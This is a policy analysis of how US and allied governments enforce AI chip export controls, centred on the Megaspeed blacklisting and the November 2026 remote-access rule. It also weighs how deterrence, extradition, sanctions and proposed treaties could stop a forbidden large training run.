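The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud-computing company and Nvidia partner, shows how slowly a blacklist can work. The Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring chip shipments, according to The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026). In May 2025 the department asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list.

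CNA's *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore* (2026) reports that Singapore's police and customs had begun their own investigation in February 2025 into whether several companies, including Megaspeed, had made false declarations when buying servers. On 24 June 2025 BIS officers inspected Megaspeed's premises. The American agencies describe this as a joint check with Singaporean police. Singapore calls it a voluntary check by BIS and says it had not known of any American interest in the company until that day, which would mean that two friendly governments had been investigating the same firm for four months without sharing information.

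Singapore's police interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive on the day of the inspection and impounded her passport. They returned it in February 2026 after finding too little evidence that she had committed an offence over the declarations, but warned her for giving inaccurate information about her role. They are still investigating the company and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

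Megaspeed may have kept getting Nvidia hardware after Nvidia stopped selling to it. According to NDTV's *Months Before Nvidia Row, US Urged Indonesia To Raid Megaspeed Unit* (2026), shipping records reviewed by Reuters show Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary importing Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026, from suppliers that included a subsidiary of the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte. So some hardware seems to have arrived after June 2025. Nvidia sells most of its chips through companies that build them into servers, and each of them must also refuse a customer to cut it off.

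Early in 2026, Indonesian police searched a Megaspeed subsidiary at the FBI's request. They found apparently unused server racks and no AI chips, a senior official told The Straits Times on condition of anonymity (*Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*, 2026). The official said investigators believed that much of the hardware had gone on to China. His account is a serious lead, but it isn't proof. No authority has publicly found that Megaspeed broke the export rules, and the company says its business is lawful and complies with them. It has hired an American law firm to count its chips and check its compliance.

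On 16 November 2026 the American agencies confirmed that Megaspeed was under criminal investigation. A week later BIS put it on the Entity List with six other companies, citing a significant risk that they would divert advanced computing products. The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO* lists Megaspeed's parent company and its Indonesian and Thai affiliates among the six. Suppliers will probably not get licences to sell to them. Shipments already in transit had a 30-day grace period.

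Listing a company is quicker than convicting it, but mistakes are more likely. One of the six, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba called the listing a mistake and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*.

### What the blacklisting added

A blacklist can deter companies only if they expect to be put on it, and BIS was slow to list Megaspeed. It did so 17 months after the inspection in Singapore, long enough for a developer to complete five 100-day training runs in a row. The listing followed two weeks of press reports and public criticism from senators and the Treasury Secretary, and might have taken longer without that pressure. BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025, and Reuters had reported in June that the United States was holding off on listing DeepSeek and the memory maker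 CXMT, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

McGuire, the former American official, pointed out that BIS had left out the footnote it uses to extend a listing to foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so he thought the listing would have almost no effect on Megaspeed's access to them. According to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, a BIS spokesman disagreed and said that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed was now unlawful, wherever the chip was made.

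BIS seems to be right about the most powerful chips. The foreign direct product rule for advanced chips already covers them worldwide, as Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains. The possible gap is for less powerful chips made abroad, though a supplier would be taking quite a risk by relying on it.

### Renting the chips instead

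A developer needs chips for only a few months and does not have to own them. American law restricted shipments to China and to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, but Chinese companies could still rent capacity in other people's data centres, including in Southeast Asia, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Renting did not require them to forge documents or move servers. The New York Times has reported that a Malaysian data centre, due to open in 2027 with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers, is expected to supply a Chinese technology giant.

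A Chinese company that rents chips abroad risks US pressure on the host country and the owner switching the chips off. A company with smuggled chips in its own building runs neither risk. But renting gives access to the newest hardware at roughly a normal price, and the customer can copy the finished model home in a few hours.

BIS now says that part of this business was illegal all along. Its existing rules required a licence for chips supplied "for" a Chinese company. BIS reads this as covering a data centre if a Chinese company bought its chips, directly or indirectly, or used more than half of its computing power, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). It advises anyone who broke the rule on this reading to report themselves, including data-centre owners who thought they were acting legally.

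### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to any foreign data centre if the exporter knows the site will give companies based in certain countries access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance). That is the computing power of about 750 H100s, little more than 1% of the number needed to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days.

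The countries include China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A foreign subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is based in China. Customers can't get around the limit by splitting the work between sites that share computing resources, because BIS adds linked data centres together. The limit also covers indirect access, such as renting through a middleman, and BIS says it applies when a company from elsewhere trains a model on behalf of a Chinese one.

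Exporters have to find out how the data centre checks its customers and who owns those customers. If the data centre won't tell them enough, BIS will presume that the exporter knew about the forbidden use. The rule makes private companies do much of the policing, as FATCA did with banks. Chip sellers have a strong reason to ask questions, since they could lose their right to export, but they will rely on the data centre's answers. They may be more careful than the firms that Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested, but they will still struggle to see through a well-made shell company.

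The rule also applies after chips are delivered. A data centre that later starts renting more than the limit to Chinese companies needs a licence, even if it has had the chips for years. Sites that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes an exemption for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops. Owners who use the exemption must file a report with BIS, but BIS can't tell from the building or its electricity bill whether the chips are recommending products or training a language model.

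### Pressure on the transit countries

The second part of the rule now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers more likely than most countries to be used for diversion. Holland & Knight describe a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. Eight months earlier, senators had written to the Commerce Department asking it to reconsider licences for chips going to intermediaries in Southeast Asia (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

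Companies headquartered in the United States don't need the new country licence if they report their shipments every month. An American cloud company can therefore keep building in Malaysia without one, while a local competitor has to apply. The limit on renting to Chinese companies applies to both. Exempting the host country's largest investors makes the policy easier to sustain, but it penalises local firms for offences that most of them had nothing to do with.

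When BIS decides on licences, it will consider how well each country's export controls work and how far the country cooperates on enforcement. Host governments therefore have something to gain by acting, which makes the rule more like the FATF grey list than like the controls on China. However, case-by-case licence reviews offer much less certainty than an agreed action plan.

The rule also openly threatens governments. BIS says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and consider restricting imports from them, requiring new chip licences, or lowering their standing in the American export-control system. It could also blacklist the people and companies involved. This threat might be more effective than any prosecution, because trading states such as Malaysia and Singapore have no stake of their own in China's AI. But BIS promises only to consider these measures, and after its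 delay over Megaspeed, a host government might reasonably doubt that it will act quickly.

China's foreign ministry has objected to the Megaspeed investigation as an abuse of export controls and interference in China's trade with other countries, and has promised to protect its interests. The transit countries also trade with China, so they may face pressure from both sides.

### What Singapore and Malaysia have done

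Singapore has the stronger enforcement record. Between February 2025 and July 2026, it charged four people and four companies with offences including fraud over the purchase of servers, CNA reports. Police also barred the disposal of a house worth about S$55 million. Fraud by false representation carries up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as the American conspiracy charge.

Singapore brought fraud charges because it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. It alleges that buyers lied to suppliers about who would use the servers, which would be a crime regardless of American rules. Other transit states could copy this approach, which lets a government act without seeming to take orders from Washington. But it may be harder to show that anyone deceived a supplier if people inside the company know where the servers are going, as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro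 case.

The servers went on to Malaysia, where Singapore could not track them. Singapore's home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, said in March 2025 that his government had "no visibility beyond our borders" and had asked Malaysia and the United States for information, according to CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*. He also said the case began with an anonymous tip-off, not an American request.

Singapore says American help has been slow. It wanted records from Super Micro, but the company gave only limited cooperation, so in July 2025 Singapore asked American officials to press it. Singapore repeated the request several times from September. In November 2026 its home affairs ministry said it had still received little in response. By then the United States was preparing to make chip licences for Singapore depend partly on how well Singapore cooperated with BIS.

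Malaysia was the last known stop for many of the servers in these cases. Since July 2025 it has required a permit to export American AI chips or move them through the country, but this catches smugglers only if they apply for a permit or customs officers stop them. In November 2026 its trade minister said that data centres would also have to disclose how many AI chips they import and how much power they use, though this was not yet law when he announced it.

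Comparing a site's power draw with its reported chip count could be useful, because each figure can be used to check the other. A site with 10,000 H100s needs roughly 10 megawatts when they are all working. If it reports that many chips but draws only two megawatts, most of them are either idle or somewhere else, and an inspector would have to open the racks to find out which.

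## What limits enforcement across borders?

An American inspector can open a server rack in Malaysia only if Malaysia allows it. That legal limit is the hardest to remove, but it was not the main one in 2025 and 2026. In those years the United States often had the legal power to act against companies buying AI chips for China but did not use it, because it had too few inspectors, it feared Chinese retaliation and its officials could not agree.

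### What a state may do abroad

International law gives states much more freedom to make rules about conduct abroad than to enforce them there. The classic authority is the *Lotus* judgment of 1927, about a collision on the high seas between a French and a Turkish ship. The Permanent Court of International Justice let Turkey try an officer from the French ship, but said no state may exercise its power on another's territory without permission.

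States that agreed to cap AI training could make it a crime to exceed the cap anywhere in the world, provided they had some link to the case, such as the accused's nationality or a threat to their own security. But they could not arrest the engineers or search the data centre if the host state objected.

The ban on searches may matter as much as the ban on arrests. A prosecutor would have to prove how many FLOP a run took, and the best records would be in the data center. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American courts order cloud companies under their jurisdiction to hand over data they store abroad. That would help if the developer had rented chips from Microsoft or Amazon, but not if a local company ran its own chips.

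Governments sometimes break the rule against seizing suspects in another country without its consent. In 1990, men paid by American drug agents kidnapped a Mexican doctor accused of helping to torture another agent. The US Supreme Court ruled that he could stand trial anyway. The trial judge then acquitted him for lack of evidence, and Mexico put new restrictions on American agents working there. A government that kidnapped an AI engineer would risk a much larger dispute, and the engineer's project could probably find a replacement.

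### Extradition when the training was legal

Prosecutors can instead wait for the accused to travel, which is how most of the arrested hackers were caught. The country that makes the arrest must then agree to extradite, and most treaties require dual criminality, meaning that the act must be a crime in both countries. Hacking and fraud are crimes almost everywhere, but training a large model is not, so an engineer charged with it could safely visit any country without such a law.

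Even a country with its own cap might have to refuse extradition. Many treaties allow refusal if the act took place outside the requesting state and the requested state would not punish a similar act committed abroad. Spain wanted to try Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator, for torture in Chile, but in 1999 Britain's highest court ruled that he could be extradited only for torture after late 1988, because British law had not covered torture abroad before then. States with a cap would therefore need to apply it to training abroad, and to do so before the run began.

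Prosecutors can get around dual criminality by charging a more ordinary crime. In December 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief, at the request of the United States, which accused her of misleading the bank HSBC about Huawei's business in Iran. Her lawyers argued that the case was really about American sanctions that Canada did not share. A Canadian judge disagreed in 2020, because lying to a bank is fraud in Canada too.

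An AI developer who lied to a chip supplier could be charged with fraud, as the men in Singapore were. That charge would not apply to a developer who bought its chips honestly, and someone extradited for fraud normally cannot be tried for anything else.

Meng's case also hurt Canada. China detained two Canadians days after her arrest and held them for almost three years, until she reached an agreement with American prosecutors and flew home. A small country asked to arrest a Chinese AI engineer would consider the risk that China might detain its citizens too.

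Engineers who stay at home are safer still, because Russia and China, like many countries in Europe and Latin America, do not extradite their own citizens. Some treaties, such as the 1970 convention on aircraft hijacking, require a state to prosecute anyone it won't extradite, and an AI treaty could do the same. But the requirement would bind only states that join, and each member would expose its own researchers to prosecution for the same offence, so a state hosting a forbidden training run would be the least likely to join.

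### Can export law cover rented chips?

Export law avoids some of these problems because it regulates the goods and the companies that supply them. It works less well when a customer rents computing power, because the chips stay where they are.

For years BIS accepted that providing remote access to computing power was not an export. It said so in a January 2009 advisory opinion and confirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It reasoned that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

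In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The act would let BIS regulate remote access as it regulates exports, with licences and penalties. The senators behind a companion bill said that the existing statute does not explicitly address remote access (Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025)). WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the legislation, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. By mid-November 2026 neither chamber's bill had become law.

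BIS issued its November 2026 rule anyway, relying on its power over the hardware. If a data centre abroad switches from permitted customers to forbidden ones, BIS treats the switch as a new in-country transfer of the chips, which needs a licence. This argument is plausible because export controls have long covered how buyers use goods as well as where the goods go. WilmerHale still doubts that the statute supports every part of the rule.

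BIS has a much weaker case that some past rentals broke an October 2023 rule. The rule covers chips sent to third countries "for an entity" based in China. BIS now says this phrase "is not, and has never been limited" to entities that receive the chips, so it includes renters. An article in the National Law Review (2026) objects that the 2023 rule never said so, and that companies built data centres across Southeast Asia believing that renting was legal. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about past deployments contestable.

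BIS had recently been more lenient about a related practice. On 31 May 2026 it told exporters that they needed a licence to sell chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, but that buyers could keep using the chips they already had. In *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), FDD, a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, took this as an admission that such sales had gone on for over a year. A company fined for past rentals could cite that guidance and the opinions of 2009 and 2014 to argue that it had no fair warning.

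A court may not settle the dispute soon. The export-control statute exempts BIS from most of the ordinary procedures for challenging federal rules, so a court might hear the dispute only if BIS penalises a company and the company fights the penalty. Most companies won't fight, because they need more chips. The rule warns data centres that carry on without a licence of "future export restrictions", which BIS can impose without first winning the dispute.

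In countries where the chips themselves need a licence, BIS can also take the legally safer route of attaching conditions to the licence. Its January 2026 policy on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register, already requires buyers to prevent unauthorised remote access. Even if a court struck down the limit on rentals, BIS could probably set similar conditions in the five countries that the November rule added. Those conditions would not apply to the exempt American-owned recipients.

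A clear statute would remove most of the doubt, but Congress would have to choose its scope carefully. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy think tank IAPS, calls the Senate's definition of cloud infrastructure too narrow. The House text is broad and covers access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". A broad law leaves fewer gaps, but it makes more cloud companies investigate ordinary customers, and some of those customers will move to providers that ask fewer questions.

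The rule also leaves out data centres inside the United States, as the National Law Review article points out, because chips installed there have never been exported. It would not stop a Chinese company from renting chips there, but American courts and police can enforce the law in those buildings. Members of a training treaty could likewise each regulate the data centres on their own territory, without arguing about what counts as an export.

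### Too few inspectors

BIS has always been small for its job. Its budget for fiscal 2026 was $235 million, and it asked Congress for $450 million for 2027, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. The request would pay for 290 more enforcement agents, 57 more staff to develop leads and prosecute cases, and 38 engineers.

The staff shortage is worst abroad. In June 2025 BIS had 12 export control officers stationed overseas to check on foreign buyers, and it wanted 30 (Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025)). Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* gives the number as 25 at the time of the 2027 request, which would raise it to more than 65. These officers cover all the goods BIS controls, including machine tools and aircraft parts, in every country that buys them.

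In June 2026 the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026) reported that officers make post-delivery checks on less than 1% of the items exported to China and Hong Kong each year. If BIS picked shipments at random and checked one in a hundred, a smuggler who sent 20 shipments would have an 18% chance of at least one check (1 − 0.99²⁰). Because BIS looks for suspicious buyers instead, the chance is higher for a careless smuggler. It may be lower for a careful one, since the figure covers exports declared for those destinations and smuggled chips usually leave with papers for somewhere else. A check can also fail to detect smuggling, as allegedly happened with the dummy servers in the Super Micro case.

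Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that the bureau was doing its job "more strongly than ever" and that penalties before the Trump administration had been "anemic" (Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*). Fines have grown, but BIS can impose them only after someone has found a violation, and outside auditors doubt that it knows what staff it needs to find more. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025) summarises an audit which found that BIS had done no long-term workforce planning since 2016, although its work had grown a great deal.

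More staff would cost little compared with the value of the trade they police. BIS wants $151.9 million for the new agents and overseas officers, or about $460,000 for each of the 330 posts. The servers that prosecutors say the Super Micro defendants diverted in about three weeks were worth more than three times the full $151.9 million. Roll Call reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee the new agents would pay for themselves through fines. He may be right, but a bureau that depends on fines could be tempted to pursue rich American exporters with sloppy paperwork rather than foreign brokers who can't be made to pay. More funding also won't make other countries accept more American inspectors.

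Informants could report some cases that inspectors miss. Employees of a server company or a data centre often know where the equipment went, and Singapore's investigation began with an anonymous tip. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would give whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines their information leads to, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill still needed House approval, and it would require an investigation within 60 days of any credible tip, so BIS would need people to investigate.

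### What chip location checks would add

A trusted server can help verify a chip's location by timing its replies. The server sends the chip a random message, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of five milliseconds or less means the chip is at most about 500 kilometres away by cable. A round trip between Singapore and Shenzhen, which are about 2,600 kilometres apart, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

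Such a test could show that a chip sold to Singapore was not in China, but not whether it had moved across the border to Malaysia. A slow reply proves little, since networks are often congested. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip from the internet, but investigators could then start by looking for the chips that did not reply. The test would still be a big improvement on sending 65 officers to visit warehouses, and dummy servers could not reply to it.

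In its current form, the Chip Security Act would require either location tracking for chips or a way of monitoring inventory. The version Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 gave companies six months to add location checks to controlled chips (MeriTalk, *Sen. Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips*). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). It had not yet become law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

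Nvidia and other companies had called tracking untested and perhaps technically impossible. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to install software that can track the location of Nvidia's processors for government audits. The software seems to show that tracking is possible, but nobody outside the company has shown how well it resists customers who try to cheat.

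A government would have more time and skill than a smuggler to defeat location checks on chips. If it extracted a chip's secret key, it could use a computer in Singapore to respond to the checks while the chip was in a bunker elsewhere. Location checks also don't reveal what a chip is computing, so a state that trained a forbidden model in a declared data centre would pass every check. And any requirement for these checks will miss many of the millions of chips already sold.

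Adding tracking to chips may hurt the seller more through lost trust than through engineering expense. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged tracking and shutdown features in its H20 chip, citing American lawmakers' proposals on chip tracking. Nvidia denied that the chip had such features. Buyers who fear that the US government could use them against them have another reason to choose Chinese chips.

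### Blocking laws

Governments can forbid companies to obey foreign sanctions. The European Union did this in 1996 with its blocking statute, which bars EU companies from complying with certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. The statute also lets them sue for losses those sanctions cause. The EU updated it in 2018, when the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran.

Large European companies left Iran anyway. The French oil company Total gave up a gas project there, explaining that American banks were involved in more than 90% of its financing. Losing those banks was a greater danger than an EU fine. In 2021 the EU's highest court made it harder to comply quietly with US sanctions, ruling that a company may have to prove in court that it dropped an Iranian customer for a reason other than the sanctions. But the court also said that judges must consider how much the company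 would lose by disobeying the United States.

China has stronger means of making companies choose between its laws and foreign ones. Under a 2021 law, it can punish those who help carry out foreign sanctions against it, and Chinese firms can sue them for damages. In February 2025 it blacklisted PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein, after accusing the company of boycotting cotton from Xinjiang. American law bans most imports from that region because of forced labour.

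How much this threatens a chip supplier depends on what it still has in China. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from there, so it has little to lose, while ASML gets about a fifth of its sales from China. Governments enforcing a training cap could compensate suppliers for their losses, but that might become very expensive. They could also act together, so that a supplier that obeyed the blocking law would lose its customers in all of their countries.

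### Rare earths and the truce of 2025

China has resisted most effectively by withholding its own supplies. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets for cars, weapons and factory machinery. In April 2025, after new American tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven of them. Within weeks, some car factories abroad had to stop production.

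On 29 September BIS announced its Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by listed ones. Without such a rule, a listed company can buy through a subsidiary that BIS has not named. On 9 October China extended its controls to five more rare earths and to some foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths make up as little as 0.1% of the value. The control on foreign-made goods copied the idea behind the American foreign direct product rule.

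Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff, then met Xi at the end of October and agreed a truce. China suspended the October controls for a year. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule from 10 November, six weeks after announcing it (Cross, *BIS's 50% Affiliates Rule*, 2025). That suspension was due to end in November 2026, but BIS extended it to 10 January 2027 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026).

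The deal covered tariffs and much else, so rare earths may not be the only reason the United States spared Chinese subsidiaries from the rule. But it did give up an enforcement measure to get supplies back, and it would face the same choice if it tried to stop a Chinese training run. Few other states could retaliate like this. Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, for example, have no comparable leverage over American factories.

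The remedy is to build mines, refineries and magnet plants outside China, and buyers will pay more for their output. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought a $400 million stake in MP Materials, an American rare-earth producer, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years at nearly twice the market price at the time. The company planned to open its large new magnet factory in 2028. Until such plants are running, China can cut off supplies in response to an export control much faster than the United States can replace them.

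### A government that disagrees with itself

American officials also have a financial reason to approve chip sales to China, because the government now earns more from approving a sale than from refusing one. Trump said that the 25% charge on H200 sales to China would go to the United States government, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). A 25% charge on the $2.4 billion of licensed sales that Nvidia reported for the three months to October 2026 would raise $600 million, about two and a half times BIS's budget for fiscal 2026. Actual receipts may differ, because the reported sales may not match the value taxed.

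Companies also lobby for sales. In 2025 Nvidia and the White House got Congress to drop a bill that would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. The bill's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, said Nvidia had spent $5 million on the campaign against it. By December 2026, after the Megaspeed scandal, a successor called the AI Overwatch Act was in the defence bill alongside the Chip Security Act. Eastland reports that the Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and includes provisions against remote access, which could settle part of the argument over BIS's authority.

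The departments disagree as well. Officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury vote on additions to the Entity List, but Commerce publishes them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department, State, the Pentagon and the US Trade Representative had agreed for months that Megaspeed belonged on the list, "but Commerce has the pen" (Townhall's *Megaspeed Finally Put on Commerce Blacklist* (2026)). The November rule on rentals was formally a Commerce rule, but it came with an unusual statement that Treasury and the National Security Council had directed it.

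Megaspeed was one of many companies waiting. The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that the committee had approved blacklisting DeepSeek, CXMT and over 100 other companies in 2025, but that Commerce held off to avoid a new quarrel with Beijing. Dozens more companies that officials had identified as selling restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities were not listed either.

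The gap in new listings lasted more than 13 months, until Commerce listed Megaspeed. Freedom Bunker's *Megablacklisted* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren dated its start to 9 October 2025, the day China announced its wider rare-earth controls. The gap continued through the truce, and by June a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies had already called it the longest in over a decade. Investigators had finished their work on the companies that the committee had approved for listing, and several departments had found the evidence persuasive, but those companies had no chance of being punished while Commerce held back the list.

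Congress could limit this discretion. A bill prompted by the scandal would have given Commerce 30 days to decide whether to list Megaspeed, and a general law could require it to publish every approved listing by a deadline. States with a training cap could go further and make penalties automatic unless a majority voted to stop them. A smuggler or a foreign government would then have more reason to believe the threat. But the president could no longer hold back a listing in return for rare earths or a released prisoner, and the penalty would take effect even if the target was ready to retaliate and the government imposing it was unprepared for the retaliation.

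## Would these measures deter a large training run in a state outside the rules?

Sanctions, charges and chip controls would probably deter most companies from a forbidden training run, and most governments that merely host one, but probably not a government that thought its survival depended on the model. Other states might still stop such a government by keeping chips from it, but only if it didn't already have enough. No agreed cap is in force, so these conclusions are inferences from the earlier cases and from arithmetic about chips.

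### What proposed agreements would do about outsiders

The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group whose researchers fear that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, would wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. This limit is so low that Apertus, which used almost seven times as much compute, would have put Switzerland in breach.

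Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to any country outside the treaty. They would also need authorisation to sell it other chips made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, including many of those in phones and cars. A country that stayed out would therefore put its other industries that rely on these chips at risk, as well as its AI industry.

If a state outside the rules trained a forbidden model, member states would usually start with trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that, or immediately in an emergency, any member with credible evidence could hack the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and the conditions on which it would stop, and other members would promise not to retaliate. A member that wanted to leave would have to give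 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its chips.

Scher and colleagues admit that governments currently lack the will to sign such a treaty, and that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the NPT. The legal basis for using force is also doubtful. The draft treaty relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack, and a training run isn't one. Members can promise not to retaliate against each other, but that promise wouldn't bind a non-member they bombed.

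The draft offers no good way to respond if the United States or China, its two leaders, breaks the rules. The governing council would start with only those two members and decide by consensus, so it could not call for sanctions on either. Bombing a data centre in either country would risk nuclear war. The threat of force is more believable against a small country, but the strikes on Iran show that an attack can end inspections as well as destroy equipment.

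In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge suggests a milder arrangement called the Secure Chips Agreement. Countries could import large numbers of state-of-the-art AI chips only if an international agency found that they followed its safety rules. A country that broke the rules would lose access until it complied again. The agreement would need the active support of only five chip-supplying economies: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield expects them to want it because they would not tolerate a "compute haven", a state that attracts AI developers by having no rules.

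This design deals with a problem that Libya and Iran exposed, because a government would know what it got for complying and could keep getting it. But the offer is worth little to a country that can make its own chips or smuggle in enough. Belfield also expects the agreement to increase friction with China and draw complaints that it divides the world unfairly. Writing in 2024, he thought smuggling was small and that American chip controls would last because both parties supported them. But CNAS's median estimate is that smugglers got 140,000 chips into China that year, and the United States has since licensed chips it had previously banned. A government might reasonably wait to see whether it could get the chips without accepting the safeguards.

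### Would governments that see the danger police themselves?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) think an agreement on superintelligence would need little enforcement. They argue that racing to build it makes sense only if the winner gains a decisive military advantage, but the prospect of that advantage gives rivals a reason to attack the project before it finishes. The winner could also lose control of a system capable of defeating any army, and the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government. A state that understood these risks would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and would race only if it expected others to.

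Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. In Katzke and Futerman's example, two states get 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a state thinks the other will hold back with probability *h*, its average result is 10*h* if it holds back and 2*h* + (1 − *h*) if it races. Holding back is better whenever *h* is above one in nine, so inspections would not need to be very reliable.

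The result depends heavily on how much a state values winning alone. If it puts that value at 9 instead of 2, holding back is the better choice only if it is more than 50% sure that the other state will too. If it puts the value at 12, racing is better whatever the other state does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and inspection without penalties does not solve it. A government that was confident it could control its own AI and badly wanted to dominate its rivals could easily see the payoffs that way.

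The argument is also about superintelligence, while a practical treaty would cap compute. Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, and a government training one more could sincerely believe it was nowhere near building anything dangerous. Fear of superintelligence will therefore do less to enforce a more cautious cap. Katzke and Futerman make a good case for a treaty between great powers that already agree about the danger, but it isn't much help with a state that disagrees.

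### How large the penalty would have to be

Punishment deters a run only if its cost times its probability exceeds the gain from the run (p × C > G). In a made-up example, if a forbidden run is worth $10 billion and the penalty would cost $20 billion, the chance of punishment has to exceed 50%. If the chance is only 10%, the penalty has to exceed $100 billion.

A company can't lose more than it has. If it is worth $60 billion, a 10% chance of losing everything costs it $6 billion on average, which is less than the $10 billion gain. Larger fines won't change that, so to deter it, other states would have to raise the chance of punishment above one in six. They could probably do that if the company needed foreign suppliers, banks or customers, because governments can cut off access to those without arresting anyone. Fujian Jinhua largely stopped production within months of losing its American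 supplies.

A tolerant host has much less to gain, because it gets rent, taxes and jobs but not the model. If hosting is worth $500 million and the country could lose $10 billion in trade, a chance of punishment above 5% is enough to deter it. Switzerland and Cambodia both gave in when the business they protected began to endanger something more valuable. But a host might not know what its tenant is training, and the tenant could move to another country, as hidden money moved between tax havens.

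A government that thinks its survival is at stake might value the model at $5 trillion, or refuse to put a price on it. Even a guaranteed penalty of $1 trillion would then fail to deter it. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their nuclear weapons programmes because they depended on the United States, which could threaten their security as well as their trade. The states enforcing a training cap would rarely have such leverage over a government outside it, since a country that relied on them for its defence would probably have joined.

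They can also try to reduce the gain. The basic condition assumes that the run will succeed. If the chance of success is *q*, the condition becomes p × C > q × G. Suppose chip controls cut *q* to 20% in the original example. The expected gain falls from $10 billion to $2 billion, so a $20 billion penalty deters the run if the chance of punishment is above 10%, rather than 50%. Denying chips therefore makes deterrence easier even when it doesn't stop the run by itself. Inspections of rival states can also lower G if the government wants the model mainly because it fears that others are training one.

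Agreement among the enforcers matters as much as the size of the penalty. Suppose that under MIRI's draft, a $10 billion training run has a 60% chance of being detected in time, and that the United States and China are each 70% likely to support sanctions. If they decide independently, the chance of joint sanctions is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 29%. The sanctions would then have to cost the offender more than $34 billion to deter the run.

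### How many chips a forbidden run needs

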